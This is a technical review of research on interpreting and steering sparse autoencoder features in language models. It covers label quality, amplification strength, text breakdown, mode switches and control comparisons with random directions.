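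The tokens a feature promotes can still help researchers find text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features from Gemma-2 2B, which had no known activating text. For each one, they had a language model write 150 sentences based on its VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions, and built 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens the two methods had identified. Among the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of the features from MLP layers.

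This shows that many of the features were not dead, but it is weaker evidence that their output descriptions were correct. In 73% of the successful cases, a two-token prompt was enough, consisting of the marker that begins every text and one of the identified tokens. The written sentences succeeded in only 12%. Because each feature got 1,600 attempts, some successes may be due more to the number of attempts, or to the odd format of a two-token text, than to the meaning of the tokens.

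### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on the texts that activate them and the words they promote. Both scores start from the 20 tokens closest to the feature's decoder direction, as in VocabProj.

The input score measures whether the feature activates on those 20 tokens. The researchers take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each that activates it most. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20.

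The output score measures whether amplification makes the 20 tokens more likely. The researchers strongly amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and probability $p$, they calculate

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the ordinary model. For a token near the top of the ranking, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly how much probability the token gained.

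Feature 9508, in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, scores 0.82 on input and 0.000005 on output. It activates on the word "primary", and its 20 tokens include many forms of that word. When Arad and colleagues amplified the feature moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a teacher. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, with an occasional "primary school". They explain that the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary".

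They class the moderate result as no steering effect, though the mention of a teacher may be an early sign of the shift towards "school". A word count at the higher strength would certainly find a shift, but a researcher who saw only the words might relabel the feature "education". The low output score means only that amplification doesn't promote the tokens closest to the feature's own direction, so amplification can still change the output.

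A feature for "hair" in layer 22 shows the reverse pattern, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it at a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

A few features have high input and output scores, and they too tend to promote words that often appear with the word they activate on. A feature for "contact" produced "lenses", one for "long" produced "term", and one for "missions" produced "statement". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using statistics on which words occur together in web text. They found that features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to promote words that often accompany their top token, whatever their output score. The feature from Chalnev and colleagues that activates on "say" and leads to "hello" also fits this pattern. If a feature activates on one particular word, researchers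 should therefore include the words that usually follow that word in their written predictions.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, so a randomly chosen feature would probably do little to promote its own tokens.

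Removing features with low output scores made steering more effective. The best evidence comes from the AxBench benchmark, where keeping only Gemma-2 9B features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The paper reports an improvement of two to three times because it uses the lower scores that Wu and colleagues originally published as its baseline. The filter also removes concepts from the test, so the higher averages describe only the remaining features and don't show that any particular concept became easier to steer.

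### Finding a feature for Portuguese

A label can describe almost perfectly which texts activate a feature and still be a poor guide to how strongly the feature promotes the concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search Gemma-2 9B for features that represented 20 concepts, then compared each agent's choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. On average, the reference features scored 98.9 out of 100 for distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, but 57.8 for steering. The best agents reached 92.9 and 31.5.

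The two scores use different scales. The steering score is based on a judge's 0-to-4 rating of how strongly the output expresses the concept. A score of 57.8 means that amplification raised this rating about 2.3 points above the better of two comparisons, the ordinary model and a random direction. On average, the reference features had a substantial effect, though it was far from the maximum.

For Portuguese text, the agents chose features with very different effects. Amplifying the features that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna selected produced no Portuguese on six test prompts. When asked to introduce itself, the model began in English with Luna's feature amplified, but began "Olá! Eu sou Gemma" with the feature that GPT-5.6 Sol selected.

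The four features that failed to promote Portuguese weren't good at detecting it either. The feature Opus 5 chose was more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation. The other three didn't activate on a Portuguese passage about rain, but did activate on an English warranty. Their failure to promote Portuguese is therefore weak evidence that a feature can detect a language without promoting it.

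Sol's feature separated Portuguese texts from the others perfectly, but its activations were weak. It scored 4 on a measure of how prominently a feature responds compared with the rest of the autoencoder, where 100 would match the reference feature. Yet it steered slightly better than the reference feature, scoring 88.8 compared with 85.0. In a real estate task, a feature that also responded to some advertisements unrelated to housing steered better than a more selective one, though more of the replies broke down. How strongly or selectively a feature responds to a concept is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on the output.

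### Why an accurate label may come with no lexical shift

If amplifying a well-labelled feature doesn't change the word counts, the feature may only detect its concept. Later layers can use what it detects to compute something else, so it may be useful without promoting any word. A Portuguese detector, for instance, could help the model interpret a word that also exists in Spanish, while other features determine the language of the reply.

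In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for this division using weights alone. They compared each feature's encoder with the model's input token embeddings, and its decoder with the unembedding. They checked whether the best-matching tokens on each side formed a coherent group, such as different forms of one word.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the earliest layers had a coherent group on the input side, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of features with a coherent group on the output side rose from near zero to more than half at the last layer. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the pattern barely changed when they varied the output-side thresholds.

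The Gemma-2 models showed no such split. They use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens, and their features' encoders and decoders point in similar directions. VocabProj may therefore mostly recover what activates an early Gemma feature. This could explain why feature 9508's vector is closest to "primary" even though amplifying the feature produces "school".

#### The wrong layer

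A direction may also have little effect because researchers add it at an unsuitable layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with prompts that have one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". Billa applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer of Gemma-2 2B and checked whether the correct answer ranked first. The correct answer never ranked first up to layer 15 of 26 for any of the five kinds of prompt. Accuracy then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

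The information was often present much earlier. A small trained network could recover the next item in a sequence, such as a day of the week, from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, although the unembedding could not yet decode it. Steering with difference-in-means vectors had no effect on these questions in the middle layer and worked only in late layers.

The middle layer is sometimes a good choice. Templeton and colleagues used it to amplify a Golden Gate Bridge feature, and in Billa's tests it worked for a direction linked to refusal in a small Llama model. Billa suggests that autoencoder features might succeed where difference-in-means vectors fail, but didn't test this on the factual questions. Amplifying a feature also adds a vector to the residual stream, so it may have the same problem.

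#### No characteristic words

Some features have roles that no list of words can capture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that VocabProj and TokenChange may struggle with features that represent a position in the text. For example, amplifying a feature for the first word of a sentence might produce more capital letters, but converting the text to lower case before counting would remove that difference.

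Other features help determine which earlier positions the model attends to. Liu and Deng identified such features from how their decoder directions interact with the next layer's attention weights, then removed them one at a time. Across their tests, the median change in attention from removing a feature that affects a position's query vector was at least 43 times the median change from removing a matched control feature. Changing attention can change the words that follow, but which words follow depends on what the earlier positions contain.

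Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied what they call "pointer-like" features, which seem to carry out an operation. In one task, Gemma-2 2B read a string of random words in which "enlarged" followed the pattern "attorney impair georgia all berry". When the pattern appeared again, the model had to write "enlarged". Other prompts used different words, but the model always had to find the earlier pattern and copy the word that followed it.

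Researchers looked for features that were active at the last token of at least 90% of a task's prompts. They found only a few, but these were important to the task. In a related task, where the model had to match words in the prompt to an arbitrary label, removing nine such features from one autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

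They then removed each feature separately and compared how the logits changed from prompt to prompt. For pointer-like features, the changes mostly had no common direction. This makes sense if the feature helps the model copy a word, because the word is different each time. In a test with 50 prompts, amplifying such a feature might raise 50 different words by one use each. None of them would stand out in a pooled count, even if the feature was doing exactly what its label described. (Hoang and colleagues removed features instead of amplifying them, so the effects of amplification could be less scattered.)

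Shi and colleagues' task features may also be pointer-like, since they too were active at the end of most prompts for a task. If so, the words most likely to rise consistently are those that suit every prompt in the task, such as "Chinese" and "final", rather than the words of a particular translation or solution.

Even features linked to facts do not always promote a fixed set of words. Hoang and colleagues found that features involved in recalling a city's country had more organised effects than the pointer-like features, but those effects usually varied along several directions. Consistent effects along a single direction were rare across all the autoencoders they tested.

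### Predicting which features will shift words

Researchers could learn more from the absence of a shift if they knew beforehand that amplifying the feature should change the output. The quality of the feature's label is only a limited guide to whether it should. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each one on how well its labels predicted activations and how well its features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better.

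Running the amplified model briefly was more useful for choosing which features to steer. They selected the features whose amplification most changed how sharply the model concentrated its probability on its top few tokens. In Gemma-2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score raised it to 0.233. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because they tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

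The paper also reports that the link between labels and steering disappears after this selection. But the correlation it calculates, −0.07, is between the quality of an autoencoder's labels and the percentage improvement from selecting features. It shows that autoencoders with better labels didn't gain more from the selection, not that label quality is irrelevant among the selected features.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict steering without running the model. For features linked to refusing harmful requests, they measured how much amplification it took to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this with how closely each feature's decoder direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours in the autoencoder.

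Features with close neighbours generally needed less amplification, probably because adding one feature's direction also moves the residual stream along similar directions. In Gemma-2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed more than three times as strongly towards refusal as those of hard-to-steer features. When a feature has close neighbours, the words it promotes may therefore be partly due to them.

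The rank correlation between the closeness of a feature's neighbours and the strength it needed was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, at −0.55. In Gemma-2 2B, it was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from −0.16 to −0.27. Among the Qwen3-8B features that could be steered, closeness had almost no relation to the strength needed.

Khan and colleagues could therefore rank features moderately well in some cases, but their regression explained almost none of the variation in the exact strength required. They also tested only refusal, which they detected by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This search found 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. A feature that made the model refuse without using those phrases could look harder to steer than it was.

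*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* aims to predict whether steering a feature will have consistent effects without disturbing unrelated behaviour. It uses how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, which tokens its direction promotes, and its geometry. The most useful predictor differed between models, so researchers would need to recheck a screening rule before using it on a new model.

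The strongest predictor of steering effects is Billa's measure of whether the unembedding can already decode the answer from an intermediate layer. Across 24 concepts, the measure's highest value in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Concepts such as which continent a place is in were decodable and easy to steer, while whether a number is odd or even was hard to decode and hard to steer.

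Those correlations apply to difference-in-means vectors and to concepts with two possible answers, similar prompts and groups of similar size. When Billa compared concepts with different kinds of prompts and answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. A typical word count uses open-ended prompts and longer replies, so this measure may be much less reliable at predicting whether an autoencoder feature will produce a lexical shift.

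## Does the result change with the strength of the amplification?

A feature that seems to have no effect may only need stronger amplification. Khan and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 refusal features in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. The lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points was 2 for 23 of the features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. No strength they tried raised the rate that much for the other 12. Testing only at a strength of 2 would have missed the effect in 65 of the 88 features that have one.

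Strength can also change which words become more frequent because, in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the frequency of most words rises and then falls as the amplification gets stronger. Word counts taken at one strength therefore may not hold at others.

### Strength relative to the residual stream

Residual stream vectors differ in length between layers as well as between models. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured them in Llama 3.1 8B and found that their length grew roughly in line with the layer number, so it was around 15 at layer 15. If the decoder direction has length one, the relative strength is

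$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Some researchers set $s$ directly. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used values from 0.005 to 0.05. Those look tiny, but Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the pushes accumulate.

An average length can mislead because it depends on which text it covers. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average of 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the reply, so a strength of 500 is about a third of the prompt average but three fifths of the reply average.

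Researchers also state strength as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation, as Anthropic did when it clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. The same multiple does not carry over well to other models. The Eiffel Tower feature that Louapre amplified had a maximum of 4.77, and amplification worked best at a strength of 8.5, less than twice that maximum. Above 20, the model almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain why a much higher multiple worked in Claude.

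### Too little and too much

Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama, an open model. He added the Eiffel Tower feature's direction at layer 15, at strengths from 0 to about 14, while Llama answered 50 everyday requests. A second model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the request and being fluent.

Below a strength of 5, the replies were almost the same as usual. Between 5 and 10, they began to mention the Eiffel Tower, while fluency and relevance dropped abruptly. Most of the change happened between 7 and 9, when the added vector was about half as long as the residual stream. At higher strengths, the mentions stopped and the model wrote "E E E E E". Llama's tokeniser splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so the model was apparently repeating the first piece.

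The useful strength also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, its answer showed no obvious focus on the tower at 8 but clearly mentioned it at 11. No single strength would have worked well for both prompts.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic looked for a usable range by testing 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at steering factors from −20 to 20. On two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range.

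The damage therefore began at a similar strength for every feature, whereas Khan and colleagues found that the strength needed for an effect varied considerably. The two results come from different models and tests, but if both patterns hold within one model, some features will have an effect only at strengths that damage the model, and counting words will never show clearly what those features encode.

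Amplification can take a model off its task while its text stays readable. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) amplified a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, Claude gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a factor of 5, it chose "she" and added a remark about nursing being historically female-dominated. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching. A word count at 12 would still support the label, because "women" and "men" both appear, even though the model was no longer completing the sentence.

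Even within the usable range, amplifying a feature can also change answers on topics its label doesn't mention. Raising the same feature from −5 to 5 increased Claude's gender bias score by 10%, but also increased its age bias score by 13%. A feature labelled "pro-life" raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic measured choices between fixed answers, so these results do not show which words would have changed in free text.

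### Choosing a strength

Louapre chose a strength of 8.5 because it gave the highest harmonic mean of the three ratings, the same combined score that AxBench uses. He then tested it on 400 prompts. The average ratings were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the request and 0.78 for fluency, but the combined score averaged only 0.44. The lowest combined score above zero is 1, so at least 56% of the replies scored zero on at least one of the three ratings. Simply instructing the model to mention the tower scored 1.67.

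He improved on this by clamping the feature instead of adding its direction, lowering the temperature, and applying a repetition penalty, which lowers the logit of any token the model has already used. The penalty made the text more fluent, but it would be a poor choice for a word count because it suppresses the repeated words that the count is supposed to measure.

The best strength may also differ between features. Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen instead tried 20 strengths per feature, picked the best one using some of the replies, and scored it on the rest. Their results were much better, but they had also relabelled the features. Features with their usual labels scored about the same as in the original benchmark, so the new labels probably account for most of the improvement.

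If researchers test a label by picking the strength at which the output best fits it, the search helps produce the fit, and they will not notice if the feature does something else at another strength. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a more neutral rule, which is to search for the largest strength at which a grader model still rates the text as coherent. This rule does not use the label, but it depends on the grader detecting text that has started to break down.

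### A grid of directions and strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the standard check, steering with one feature at one typical strength, covers only one cell of a much larger grid. The columns are strengths, positive and negative. The rows are what the researchers add, which can be the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the residual stream by the same amount.

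They filled in parts of this grid for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama autoencoder was trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the other two were trained on base models. Their main tests of single features used positive and negative strengths of up to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama, chosen to suit the length of each model's residual stream vectors.

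To find candidate features, they collected 50 or 100 replies to each of 40 prompts, 20 inviting reflection and 20 practical. On the reflective prompts, each model relied on a narrow vocabulary. About 82% of Qwen's reflective replies contained at least one of eight words such as "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", compared with 0.3% of its practical replies. They ranked features by how much more active they were in replies containing these words, then labelled each feature based on the replies that activated it most.

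They sort a feature's response into three kinds. In a steady response, the rate of the feature's typical words keeps rising or falling with strength. In a breakdown, the rate changes because the text is falling apart. In a *mode switch*, the typical words give way to a different style while the text stays coherent. Their formal rule, fixed before they ran it on a large set of features, counts a response as a switch if at some strength

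- the rate of the feature's typical words is at least 30 percentage points below its peak,
- fewer than 10% of replies trip a detector for loops and very short text, and
- the ordinary model finds the text less than twice as surprising as its own.

### Three features in Qwen

The main case is a Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the replies that activated it began with something like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it while Qwen answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each. For comparison, they steered with two other features on their usual six prompts and counted replies containing any of the eight philosophical words.

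| Feature and measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| "Humans creating art": replies with a philosophical word | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Flagged as broken | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| "Metaphysical questions": replies with a philosophical word | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
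| Flagged as broken | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |

Amplifying the supposed disclaimer feature made disclaimers rarer. At +500, Qwen instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words of that kind rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Researchers who tested only −500 would see disclaimers fall slightly and think the label was right, while those who tested only +1000 would think the feature suppressed disclaimers.

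The count for the art feature rose steadily, apart from a small drop at the end. The words counted were about philosophy, so this rise doesn't support the feature's label. At high strengths, the metaphysics feature has a curve much like the disclaimer feature's, but nearly nine in ten of the replies produced by amplifying the metaphysics feature were loops or jumbled tokens. Researchers therefore have to check the text as well as the shape of the curve to tell a switch from a breakdown.

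Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the disclaimer label describes what the feature does at ordinary strengths but not what it does when amplified. Their own relabelling test suggests a simpler explanation, that the feature may encode introspection at every strength and that disclaimers are how Qwen usually begins when asked about itself. In that test, copies of Claude Opus 4.7 labelled samples without being told which were steered. For the ordinary replies that most activated the feature, both labels described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers.

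Two labellers independently labelled the steered text "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The words "applied indiscriminately to any topic" may partly reflect the prompts, because the steered samples, unlike the ordinary ones, included recipes and car repairs.

### A cleaner switch in Gemma

A Gemma feature with a similar label switched style under negative steering. At each strength, the table covers 36 replies to three reflective prompts. A reply counts as using a "we" voice if its opening sentences contain at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of them than words like "I".

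| Strength | Disclaimer | "We" voice | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At −200, the text was as varied as usual and almost never repeated itself, so the new style is a real change in how Gemma writes. A word count that ignored function words would miss it. Every reply at −200 used the "we" voice, but 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so the new style did not fully replace the old one.

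Amplification alone can be uninformative, as it is here, because Gemma already gave a disclaimer in 97.2% of its ordinary replies, which left almost no room for an increase. At +100 and +200, a feature that promoted disclaimers would look the same as one that had nothing to do with them.

### Llama's vocabulary in unrelated answers

Ordinary amplification worked most clearly on a Llama feature labelled as encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities. At +10, at least one of nine related words, including "intelligence", "brain" and "human", appeared in 80% of tomato soup recipes, 60% of explanations of a car engine and 50% of instructions for changing a tyre. At +5 and below, none of the replies to these three requests contained any of the nine words. A test at +5 would therefore have missed the large effect that appeared at twice that strength.

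The text also stayed readable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 420 replies with this feature, and their detector flagged none of them. At +10, the practical replies were slightly more varied than usual. The percentages are rough because there were only ten replies per prompt at each strength.

A Qwen feature labelled "philosophy of mind" gave similar numbers. At +1000, its words appeared in 53% to 73% of replies to the same three prompts, and the detector flagged only 2.2% of those replies. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, though, because most of the text was badly repetitive in a way the detector couldn't catch.

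### When the risen words are recycled phrases

Their detector flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, uses one word six times in a row, or has 21 identical characters in a row. Khan and colleagues used a similar filter that also checks for very improbable text, and it removed about 24% of the results at layer 20. Neither set of rules reliably catches a model that repeats whole phrases, as in "Deep in thought, deep in thought, deep in thought", where no word appears twice in a row.

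To catch this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the type-token ratio (TTR), which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The phrase above has three different words out of nine, so its TTR is 0.33. They then compared the average TTR at strength $c$ with the average for ordinary replies to the same prompts:

$$\text{diversity ratio} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TTR}}(c)}{\overline{\mathrm{TTR}}(0)}$$

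A ratio of 1 means the amplified text is as varied as usual. A reply counted as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and had a type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) above 0.60.

| Condition | Diversity ratio | Intact | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, self-disclaimer, +500 | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, philosophy of mind, +1000, practical prompts | 0.39 | 4.4% | 2.2% |
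| Qwen, three features together, +500, practical prompts | 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, self-disclaimer, −200 | 0.98 | 88.9% | 0% |
| Llama, AI capabilities, +10, practical prompts | 1.09 | 83.3% | 0% |

Where Qwen's features had their largest effects, the loop detector flagged almost nothing, but the text had lost more than half its variety, and in one case nearly two thirds. Only 12 of the 96 replies in the contemplative voice were intact, compared with 89 of the 96 ordinary replies. The quotation about contemplation and introspection comes from one of those 12.

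A drop in word diversity inflates the counts of the remaining words, whatever the feature encodes. Suppose an ordinary 200-word reply contains 120 different words, so each appears 1.7 times on average. With a diversity ratio of 0.35, an amplified reply of the same length has only 42 different words, and each appears 4.8 times on average, nearly three times as often. Counting how many replies contain a word, instead of its total uses, removes much of this inflation, but it doesn't show whether those replies make sense.

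The diversity ratio has two weaknesses. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio can be misleading if amplification changes the length of the replies. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reduces this problem by calculating the type-token ratio (TTR) over segments of 50 tokens and averaging them. A jumble of unrelated words also produces a high diversity ratio. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one set of three unrelated Qwen features, the loop detector flagged 54.2% of the replies, but the diversity ratio was 1.17.

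Combining measures therefore helps. *LoopGuard* (2026) flags a run as a loop only if its type-token ratio (TTR) is low, it compresses unusually well and it continues almost to the length limit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not check their cut-offs against human ratings, so the exact point at which text stops being coherent remains a matter of judgement.

### Why likelihood is a poor check

Researchers can also look for breakdown by averaging the negative log probability that the unsteered model assigns to the tokens in each amplified reply. Gibberish sometimes scores high, as expected, but repetitive text can score low because it is easy to predict. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity, which is the exponential of this average.

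Perplexity is hard to interpret in Jeong's results. When he increased the steering strength from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 as the text broke down. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6, and Jeong classed the output as repetitive. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, it fell by a larger proportion, from 29.8 to 5.0, but he classed that output as coherent.

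Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and say that the likelihood check gives reversed results, because recycled phrases pass and real changes of style fail. One Qwen feature produced fragments separated by commas, with a TTR of 0.09, yet the text was only 1.3 times as surprising as usual. The contemplative voice was 6.8 times as surprising and failed the check. However, most of the contemplative replies also recycled phrases, so they are a poor example of a real change of style that was wrongly rejected. These results are better evidence that likelihood is unreliable than that it is reversed.

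### A search for more switches

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how common mode switches are by applying their rule to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 replies generated at five strengths. The rule classed 38 features as steady or flat, 11 as breakdowns, and one as a switch. The last was the feature that produced comma-separated fragments, and they rejected that classification after reading the text.

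The rule also missed the self-disclaimer feature, the case that had motivated it. For this search, each feature's typical words were nouns that recurred in the replies that activated it most. The self-disclaimer feature's nouns became more frequent at +500, but the rule was meant to find features whose typical words became less frequent.

They then searched more broadly for replies whose nouns differed most from the same feature's ordinary output. They gave the ten most changed cases that had passed their checks for broken text to blind labellers, and then to two AI verifiers per case, instructed to reject by default. All 20 verdicts were that the text had degenerated. The self-disclaimer feature at +500 ranked second on this measure, so it was presumably among the rejected cases.

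This search does not show how rare mode switches are in general. Most of the strengths that changed Qwen's style also made its text repetitive, which left little coherent text in which a switch could appear. Gemma and Llama stayed coherent at the strengths where their features had clear effects, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the 50-feature search on them. The only clean switch found so far is the one in Gemma.

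### Several features at once

Steering with a single feature can also understate that feature's effect if similar features compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added together the directions of three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. The directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as any one of them.

At +500, the combination put philosophical words from a strict list of four into 32 of 36 practical replies (88.9%), while the philosophy feature alone put them into none of 45. Most of that gap came from the combination's longer vector. At +1000, the philosophy feature alone disturbs the residual stream about as much as the combination does at +500, and it put those words into 25 of 45 replies (55.6%). The text was highly repetitive in both cases, so these counts show that the vocabulary spread, but not that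 Qwen wrote coherent philosophical recipes.

With the three features suppressed together at −500, Qwen kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented names and codes, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". A strict search found such placeholders in 7 of 72 replies. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for length and angle, damaged the text in other ways but produced no placeholders in 360 replies. The placeholders therefore seem to depend on these particular features, but they provide little evidence about any one of the three labels.

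### A random direction at equal distortion

Strong amplification might change the output just because it disturbs the residual stream, whatever the direction. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched random directions to their features by how much they lengthened and turned the stream. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream and $s$ times as long, then

$$\frac{\lVert x' \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \sqrt{1+s^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(x', x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

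With $s = 1.2$, the stream becomes 1.56 times as long and its cosine with the original falls to 0.64. Both values are close to those measured in Qwen for the philosophy feature at −1000, for 50 random directions at the same strength, and for the three features together at −500.

| | Three features | Philosophy feature alone | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with placeholders | 7 of 72 | 1 of 90 | 6 of 2,400 |
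| Flagged as broken | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Diversity ratio | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The placeholders were far more common with the three features than with random directions, and at least three of the six cases with random directions were ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". By the other two measures, random directions did about as much damage as the features. In Qwen, then, the two differed in the kind of damage they did, and the paper's summary is too strong when it says that only feature directions damage unrelated tasks.

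The contrast was sharper in the other models. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of practical replies, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama, random directions reduced diversity to between 0.90 and 0.94 of normal. At the same strength, suppressing the AI-capabilities feature reduced it to 0.27, and amplifying the feature reduced it to 0.79.

The damage to a model's text therefore depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. But these comparisons measured only damage, so they don't show whether a random direction would have made the same words more frequent.

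## Could another direction have produced the same words?

An increase in coffee words after amplifying a feature labelled "coffee" supports the label only if amplifying other directions doesn't cause the same increase. An equally large push in any direction might make those words more frequent, or amplifying a neighbouring feature with a different label might. The words might also come from the prompts, or be words the model tends to produce whenever something disturbs its activations. Researchers can test each of these explanations with its own control.

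| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any push of this size raises these words | Random directions of equal size |
| A neighbouring feature raises them too | The features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the target's |
| The words come from the prompts | Prompts unrelated to the label |
| Any disturbance makes the model write these words | Unrelated features that are active about as often and as strongly |

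### A random direction and a random feature

Comparing a feature with random directions tests whether the size of the push is enough to explain the result, while comparing it with randomly chosen features tests whether any direction the autoencoder has learned would produce the same words. The second test is usually harder to pass, because models seem to be more sensitive to features than to random directions.

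The best evidence for this comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They turned the residual stream towards a chosen direction in an early layer, without changing its length, and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small turns had little effect, but beyond some angle the effect grew quickly. They then turned the stream towards an even mixture of two directions. If the model responded only to the size of the turn, the effect of mixing two equally sensitive directions would start to grow quickly at the same angle as for either one alone.

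A mixture of two difference-in-means directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, had to go further than it would if the model treated no direction as special. The exponent $p$ measures this, with 2 meaning that no direction is special. It was about 2.3 for these directions across six models, between 2 and 2.3 for autoencoder features, and about 2 for random directions. The effect is modest, since an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further. The autoencoder result also comes from only the 33 most active features of one autoencoder. Still, it suggests that a feature can beat a random direction just because it is a feature, whether or not its label is right.

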